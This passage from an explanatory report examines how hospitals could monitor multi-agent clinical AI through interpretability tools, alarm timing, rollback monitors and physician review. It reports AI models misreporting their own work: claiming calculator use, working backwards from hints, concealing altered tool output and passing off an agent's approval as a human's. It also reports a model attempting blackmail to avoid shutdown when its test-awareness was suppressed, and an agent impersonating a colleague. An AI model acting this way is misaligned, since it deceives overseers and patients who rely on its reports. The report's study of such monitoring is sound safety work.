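The same study compared the model's written reasoning with its internal activity on arithmetic. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph contained that step.

The model then had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. In one run it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers accept that their method could have missed one. In a clinical agent, reviewers could catch this claim more easily by checking the trace, which would contain no call to a calculator.

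In another run, the prompt included a person's claim to have worked the problem out by hand and reached 4. After finding the cosine, the model was going to multiply it by 5. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for the hint or for the division moved the model away from 0.8, which confirmed that they had shaped the written step.

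The researchers also varied the suggested answer. The cosine reasoning always ended at whatever number the prompt suggested, while the model always gave 8 as the square root of 64. This perturbation test separated the faithful reasoning from the unfaithful without any access to activations. The graph added an account of the mechanism. For a hospital that has just found that referral letters sway an agent, the mechanism may matter less than how often this happens. To measure that, the hospital needs many reruns rather than one graph.

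### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs covered only a small part of the model's activity. Ameisen and colleagues roughly measured the loss in a small 18-layer model, where the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Error terms make the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms.

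The fixed attention patterns make the influence of hints especially hard to explain. In the cosine case, the graph shows how the model used the suggested 4 but not why it attended to the suggestion. An investigator who wanted to stop an agent from deferring to a referral letter would likewise be unable to tell from the graph why the agent attended to the letter.

The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and a discharge agent may read thousands. Newer tools and help from AI may have shortened that time. In the square root and cosine cases, the researchers also started with a clear guess about what they would find, which an investigator with an unexplained dosing error might not have.

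### What a model can put into words

In a July 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues asked how much of a model's internal activity is in a form that the model could report, a question that matters for every kind of reasoning log. They studied several larger Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation would tend to make the model write, now or later.

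For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation h at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual conversion from numbers to words gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could mention in many contexts, not just words it is about to write in this one.

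For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

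These reportable patterns made up no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and typically about 25 were active at once. The 10% figure measures the size of the signals, not their importance, so it doesn't show how much of its reasoning a model can report. But some of the remaining activity clearly affects what the model does. In one experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width and broke its own lines in roughly the right place. It must have tracked the length of each line, yet no number appeared in the lens, and swapping the number patterns did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

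An agent might copy last week's dose into today's order in much the same automatic way. If so, its reasoning log could omit the copying without the agent trying to hide it, because the agent had no information about the copying that it could report at the time. If someone later asked why it chose that dose, the agent might give a reason that played no part in the choice.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest reportable patterns at each token and tested the model on 14 tasks. Its answers to multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, but it did much worse on questions that needed two linked inferences. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps held the intermediate results. This supports the necessity argument for monitoring written reasoning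 on complex tasks. It may also help explain why written reasoning seemed to matter so little in the medical exam experiments, if models answer many of those questions by recall too.

### Internal warnings from agents

The lens could in principle flag an agent's misconduct before it appears in the text. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without disclosing the change. The word "hiding" appeared in the lens at the tool call, and "secret" appeared just after the wrong output arrived. In another test, the model had a subordinate agent approve its action and then presented the approval as a human's, much as a clinical agent might invent a pharmacist's approval. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens while the model wrote the message.

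However, a list of words is a crude alarm. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that someone had planted false search results, so the word described what the model was reading rather than what it was doing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, and that they can't make sense of some readouts. The basic lens also works with single tokens, so a drug name that the model splits into several tokens may not appear clearly. Because these cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for ordinary work on a ward.

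In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fictional", "fake" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. An agent that recognises synthetic patients might likewise behave better in a hospital's trial than on a ward.

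Gurnee and colleagues think the lens uses little enough compute to flag transcripts at scale, but they do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring. A harmful habit that has become automatic could bypass the reportable patterns.

### Which methods could run during care

| Method | Use during care | Access needed | Cost | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | Possible for a few high-risk orders; better suited to testing and investigations | Ability to change the input and rerun the agent | Many model runs, plus clinicians to judge which changes should matter | The changed input affects the output |
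| Probe | Yes, at every step | Activations | Labelled examples and validation for each model; then almost nothing | The activations contain a pattern linked to the property |
| Jacobian lens | Yes, for flagging | Activations and weights | One calculation per model, then one matrix multiplication per layer; someone must interpret the words | The model has a concept in reportable form; a swap can test whether it uses it |
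| Attribution graph with intervention | No, given hours of work per short prompt | Activations, weights and a trained substitute | Expensive training, then expert time for each case | Certain features helped cause this output on this prompt |

A live monitor would therefore have to rely on probes or the lens, with perturbation tests run beforehand to check whether their alarms are meaningful. Graphs are more useful for research, or perhaps for a serious incident that a developer agrees to investigate.

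None of these methods can find information that an agent never received. In the warfarin case, even a perfect reading of the anticoagulation agent's activations would confirm only that it had found no interacting drug. It would be more useful to check the discharge agent, because it received both plans. An alarm would be justified if its activations contained a pattern for "dangerous interaction" while it wrote that both plans were complete, but the absence of that pattern would not make the interaction any less dangerous.

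### Why a hospital cannot inspect a closed model

Anthropic could do these experiments because it owns the models. A hospital that uses a closed model through an interface normally receives only text, not activations, so it can't use a probe. Without the weights, it also can't calculate the Jacobian lens, train a substitute, or suppress a feature and see how the answer changes. It can still run perturbation tests, which need only the text, if the vendor lets it control what the agent receives.

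An open model removes this barrier if the hospital runs it on its own computers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that makes attribution graphs for popular open models. The library needs a trained substitute for each model, so a hospital whose model lacks one would have to pay to train one. The website Neuronpedia hosts lens readouts for open models and a tool for exploring the graphs. But findings from an open model don't explain a closed model's decisions, so the hospital would also have to use the open model for the clinical work, even if it was less accurate.

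Alternatively, the vendor could run a probe on its own servers and return a score with each answer. The hospital would then depend on a monitor it cannot inspect, made by the company whose product it monitors. The hospital could at least check the scores by sending cases with known faults, such as a referral letter with a wrong diagnosis, and counting how many the probe flagged. It would need to repeat this test whenever the vendor changed the model, because a probe fitted to one set of weights may not work on another.

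## Can a warning arrive in time and change what happens to the patient?

An accurate alarm protects a patient only if it reaches someone who understands it, has the authority to change the plan, and does so before the harm occurs. Most tests of monitors measure how many faults the monitor finds, but not what happens next.

### An order awaiting signature and a letter already sent

Suppose an agent makes an error. The monitor takes time d to detect it, the alarm takes time a to get someone's attention, that person takes time p to decide what to do, and the correction takes time c to go through. The alarm is in time if

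d + a + p + c < T,

where T is the time from the error until the agent's action takes effect. Software can often cut d to seconds, but a depends on how busy people are.

In the constructed warfarin trace, the anticoagulation agent books the late INR test at 09:05, and the discharge agent submits the orders and the patient's letter at 09:08. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 09:06, and a busy pharmacist opens it at 09:26 and decides at 09:31 to move the test. The change would go through at 09:32, 27 minutes after the error. Whether that is fast enough depends on what the hospital's software does with the orders and the letter.

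| | Orders that need a physician's signature | Letter that the software sends at once |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 11:00, when the physician signs | 09:08 |
| Time available (T) | 115 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Situation at 09:32 | Still a draft | The patient may have read it |
| What the pharmacist can do | Change the draft | Send a correction and phone the patient |
| What could still go wrong | The physician signs an old copy | The patient follows the first letter |

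A faster monitor would hardly help with the letter, because nearly all of the delay comes from the pharmacist's workload. Holding the letter until someone has dealt with the alarm would be more effective. But holding documents can also delay care, and the patient may wait hours for a bed at home or a first dose of antibiotic. For a patient with sepsis, a delayed antibiotic could do more harm than the conflict.

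How late an alarm can arrive and still be useful depends on the drug as well as the software. In the study of this drug combination, the odds of bleeding were highest on days 6 to 10, so a phone call on day 2 could still lead to an early INR test. If the error had been a penicillin order for a patient with a severe allergy, an alarm after the first dose might be useless.

The hospital also has to decide who receives the alarm. An engineer can pause the agents but shouldn't choose a warfarin dose, and a pharmacist who can propose a different antibiotic may be unable to recall a letter. If the alarm goes to the admitting physician after their shift has ended, it may go unseen until the next day.

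### Halting an agent and going back

If an error is still confined to the agents' own work, the software may be able to correct it without calling anyone. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's trajectory at fixed intervals. If it finds an error, it stops the agent, identifies the step where the error began, and returns the agent to the point just before that step to try again.

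The monitor is a small language model (4 billion parameters) that Liu and colleagues trained on about 63,000 trajectories, half of them faulty. The tasks included mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks, but no clinical work. To make the faulty trajectories, the team inserted an error into a correct one and had a language model continue from there. The errors made the task fail, added pointless steps, or made the agent carry on when it should have stopped.

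On held-out trajectories, the monitor's F1 score for detection was 81.81%, compared with 70.43% for the same model without the extra training. Finding the exact step was much harder, and the monitor did so in 53.75% of cases, compared with 5.54% for the model without that training. To count as correct, an answer had to name the right step and describe the error roughly correctly. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could get about 71.5% of the step numbers right, often by guessing.

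Location also transferred less well to new kinds of work. When the team left the simulated physical tasks out of the training data, detection on those tasks barely declined, but the location score fell from 52.54% to 38.25%. A hospital that used the monitor without clinical training data would probably see a similar drop.

These scores matter because an agent can repeat its error if the software rolls it back to the wrong step. In the warfarin trace, the mistake becomes visible at step 6, when the anticoagulation agent books the late test. If the software returns the agent to just before step 6, the agent still has the old medication list from step 2 and will probably book the same test. The software has to go back to step 2 or tell the agent to read the list again. The experiments measured detection and location but not whether agents succeeded after a rollback, so they don't show how often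 agents would repeat an error.

A monitor that runs at fixed intervals can also miss the deadline. In the eight-step warfarin trace, a monitor that checked after every fifth step would run after step 5, before the conflict, and would not run again before the discharge agent submitted the orders at step 8. A hospital would therefore need an extra check immediately before any action that leaves the system.

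False alarms are another problem. Half of the test runs were faulty, but faults should be much rarer on a ward. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty and the monitor correctly classifies about 82.5% of both faulty and sound runs, close to its average in the tests. It would catch about 8 of the 10 faulty runs and stop about 173 sound ones. Stopping a sound run may matter little if the agent just repeats a step. But if a pharmacist spent five minutes on every alarm, the 181 alarms would take about 15 hours.

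### What a rollback cannot undo

Returning an agent to an earlier step doesn't recall a letter or cancel an order that has already reached another system. Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University give an example from a simulated software company in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

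An agent restored to an earlier step may also repeat an action that has already taken effect. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But a language model rewrites its request each time, so an identifier derived from the first version may not match the second. A discharge agent that went back one step after sending a letter could send another with slightly different instructions. The software should therefore keep a list of completed actions outside the agent's memory and check it before each retry.

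### Why detected errors survived

Wang and colleagues also examined what happened between the error and the failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The tasks were mainly research questions and programming, not clinical work. For each run, an annotator recorded where the error began, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, and how they responded.

The errors typically began about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of those 19, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

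An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The usual response was to make a new plan or try again. Four responses removed part of the faulty information, but none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false information, so the same problem came back in another form. Similarly, an anticoagulation agent might respond to an alarm by only moving the INR test from week four to week three, because its plan still relies on the false information that the patient takes no interacting drug.

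No alarm led to a complete repair, but the sample contained only failed runs. If an alarm had led to a full repair, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the study can't measure how often alarms succeed, only how they fail. Even in these failed runs, agents repaired some errors. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the failure to a later error than the one human labellers had marked as decisive. In most of those runs, the agents had repaired the earlier error before a different one caused the failure.

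The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and the study reports no measure of its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. In the closest check, Claude's starting points were within one step of the human labels in 52 of the 88 runs compared, though the human labelers were answering a slightly different question.

According to the annotations, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have started again with the same fault. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, which supports the case for an auditor agent. Human review could have caught it in 31. These are judgments about what each safeguard could have done, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

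Wang and colleagues also found a fault outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs of one system in the full data set, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found these cases, so the count doesn't depend on the annotator's judgment. Clinical software should send nothing if the orchestrator or the monitor stops working.

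### A postoperative scenario

An alarm can also arrive in time but lead to the wrong repair. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several alarms with a constructed scenario about a patient recovering from surgery. The scenario combines invented faults with known weaknesses of language models, so it does not show how often such failures occur.

The patient reports a new symptom, and an agent retrieves kidney results that are 105 minutes old. The scenario's policy requires results no more than 60 minutes old for medication decisions, so the monitor blocks the agent until it has newer ones. The rest of the scenario shows what would happen without the block. The agent classifies the symptom as routine discomfort, though it classifies the same report differently when the wording changes. It drafts advice to change the patient's medication and does not alert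 the clinical staff. It then records the episode as resolved, and a follow-up task enters the nurses' queue with low priority and misses the change of shift.

The block comes before the dangerous advice but might not prevent it. Mirto and colleagues point out that the agent would fail to alert staff even with fresh kidney results. If the software fetched new results and cleared the alarm, the agent could still give the same advice unless a later check, on whether the symptom needs a clinician, stopped it. An alarm should therefore clear only when the plan has passed every check again, not as soon as the missing item arrives.

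The 60-minute limit is only an example and would be impractical on many wards. If staff measure kidney function once a day, the limit would block almost every medication decision, and clinicians would soon learn to click past it. Mirto and colleagues say hospitals would have to set such limits from their own data. They also warn against waiting for a pattern of unsafe actions before blocking one. A hospital can use the rate of unsafe actions to decide when to retest an agent, but even a single order that breaks a firm safety rule should be blocked immediately.

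### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Clinicians who receive many irrelevant alarms may start to dismiss them without reading them (alert fatigue). Clinicians may also accept a computer's output without checking it properly (automation bias). A monitor can make both problems worse, because its false alarms add to the interruptions and a clinician may take the absence of an alarm to mean that the agents' plan is safe.

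This is why requiring a clinician to review every order can offer little protection. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, argues that a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question the outputs, or receive too many recommendations. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by a scholar named Price, who thinks rushed health systems leave little room for careful oversight, especially where funding is poor. He recommends that hospitals give clinicians clear and limited duties, with training and continuing support, so that they aren't assigned oversight they can't carry out.

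In the warfarin case, the pharmacist's duty might be limited to answering one question: "This patient takes warfarin and is about to start trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Is an INR test in four weeks acceptable?" The pharmacist could answer in seconds, while reviewing the whole trace would probably take many minutes. The question also includes the evidence, so the pharmacist doesn't have to trust the monitor.

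Hospitals can learn from the alarms that clinicians dismiss. *Why do users override alerts?* examined a year of comments that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote in response to alerts. Two physicians and the language model GPT-4 each summarised the comments for eight of the alerts. Five specialists in decision support rated GPT-4's summaries higher for completeness and usefulness (3.4 against 2.7 on a five-point scale). The experiment didn't test whether the summaries led to better alerts, but it suggests a low-effort way to find rules that need repair. For example, if pharmacists keep writing that a warfarin alarm doesn't account for INR tests booked at outside clinics, the hospital can add those bookings to the monitor's data.

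It is less clear whether clinicians would make better decisions if an alarm included the agents' reasoning or their disagreements. Reading that two agents disagreed might make a physician look at the scan again. But a fluent justification might persuade the physician to accept a bad plan, particularly if it leaves out the hint that led to the plan. None of the studies described here randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see such material. A suitable trial would include cases with planted errors and count how many errors clinicians caught and how many correct plans they wrongly changed.

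### Physician review in the Stanford pilot

One of the few examples from live care is a pilot at Stanford Health Care. Stanford University (2026) reports that writing a discharge summary can take 15 to 30 minutes. Researchers there built MedAgentBrief to draft the part that describes the patient's stay. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a first version from the patient's notes, revise it in date order, check it and add citations.

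The pilot ran on one inpatient unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025, with 11 physicians. Each night, the system emailed them new drafts. A draft did not affect the patient's record unless a physician used it, so the physicians had time to check it and could reject it without undoing anything. The system produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of them (57%).

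Reviewers gave safety feedback on 100 draft discharge summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2, and judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, two independent investigators immediately reviewed that draft and decided that the instruction in question posed no risk.

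The results are encouraging, but the 100 drafts were not a random sample. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used and only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If physicians tended to reject the worst drafts, the feedback would make the system look safer than it was. Even if a random sample of 100 showed no severe harm, the true rate could still be about 3%, or roughly 11 of the 384 discharges.

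The feedback also includes only the errors that physicians noticed. TechTarget reports that the omissions typically concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that needed more emphasis. The study concluded that physicians could identify these omissions and that none changed an immediate decision. But a stable chronic condition can be one for which the patient has taken warfarin for years, and omitting it could matter a great deal if another agent has just prescribed an antibiotic. Omitting uncertainty about a diagnosis is the same problem as leaving the possible lung tumour out of a summary.

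Some physicians overestimated how much time the system saved them. Nearly a third put it at more than 15 minutes per summary, but the electronic records showed typical times of 10.7 minutes before the pilot and 7.8 minutes during it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although 2 of the 10 who answered the survey reported more burnout. The pilot had no control group, so other changes on the unit might explain the improvement.

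The pilot tested physician review of one system's drafts, not a monitor that looks for conflicts between agents. To find out how well the review worked, the researchers would have needed to find the errors the physicians missed, for example by having a second group of clinicians check the finished summaries against the charts.

### Oversight after launch

The Stanford physicians knew they were in a study, and the researchers collected their feedback. Hospitals may not keep up that level of attention once a system becomes routine. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none with a formal process for continuing oversight by clinicians. The article doesn't identify the review, so this figure is unconfirmed. Even if it is correct, some of the hospitals may have had a process that the studies didn't describe.

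Other reviews reach similar conclusions. Evans (2026) examined 32 guidance frameworks for clinical decision support that learns from data. Although 23 recommended involving health professionals at some stage, none suggested involving them in surveillance after launch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that hospitals have plenty of general advice about governing AI after launch but little evidence from systems in routine use.

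Mount Sinai has a dedicated team that tests higher-risk AI tools before launch and monitors them afterwards, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. This is difficult because there are so many tools. Mount Sinai uses more than 100, and Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month. Both use a commercial platform to reduce the work, though Mount Sinai says it can't yet automate the whole process. Teams like these mostly look for a decline in a tool's performance over weeks or months, but stopping a particular warfarin order requires someone on duty that morning.

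### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic event logs and to design the systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so they don't yet apply to clinical agents.

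The EU's rules for medical devices already apply. Mirto and colleagues explain that the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep documentation and monitor their products after sale. Official guidance describes how these duties fit with the AI Act, but it is not legally binding.

In the United States, the FDA has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify an AI device and test the changes. These plans matter for agents because a new version of the underlying model can change how an agent behaves. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft and is not binding. Mirto and colleagues conclude that regulators in both places expect manufacturers to keep traceable evidence and control changes, but that engineers still lack agreed methods for showing they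 have done so with agents.

These rules cover products that legally count as medical devices. An agent that recommends a drug dose may well qualify, while one that books a bed may not, even though a conflict between the two could harm the patient. A hospital that combines agents from several vendors may also have a complete file for each product but none for how they work together. Legal compliance would then help an investigator reconstruct the warfarin error but might do little to alert a pharmacist before the letter goes out.

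### Whether monitoring improves patients' outcomes

None of the studies described here compared patients' outcomes with and without a monitor for conflicts between clinical agents. Evidence on the agents themselves is also early. In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) searched four databases in November 2025 for clinical and biomedical agent systems that explain their decisions. None of the nine studies they found reported prospective use in care, and few described how people would supervise the system. Ardic (2026) also found relatively little prospective evaluation of clinical agents in routine practice.

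Medical AI in general has the same gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

The randomised trials of ClinGuard and Healink may not fill the gap. The ClinGuard trial's main outcomes are administrative. The Healink trial counts readmissions, but a fall in readmissions would not show whether the monitoring had contributed.

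A more direct trial would use the same agents and monitor on every ward but show the alarms to staff on only half of the wards. On the others, the software would record the alarms silently. Researchers could then compare how many dangerous orders reached patients and how many patients were harmed in each group. It would be unethical to ignore a life-threatening order detected by the silent monitor, so a safety team would have to see the most serious alarms from every ward. Intervening on those alarms would reduce the measured difference between the groups.

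Such a trial would also have to be large, because serious harm from any one kind of conflict is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of patients suffer a serious drug-related injury and the monitor halves that rate. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one that randomised wards would need more. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting unsafe orders that reach patients. They would also need to count delayed treatments and appropriate orders that staff cancelled because of false alarms, since a monitor that prevented bleeding by delaying urgent antibiotics might not benefit patients overall.
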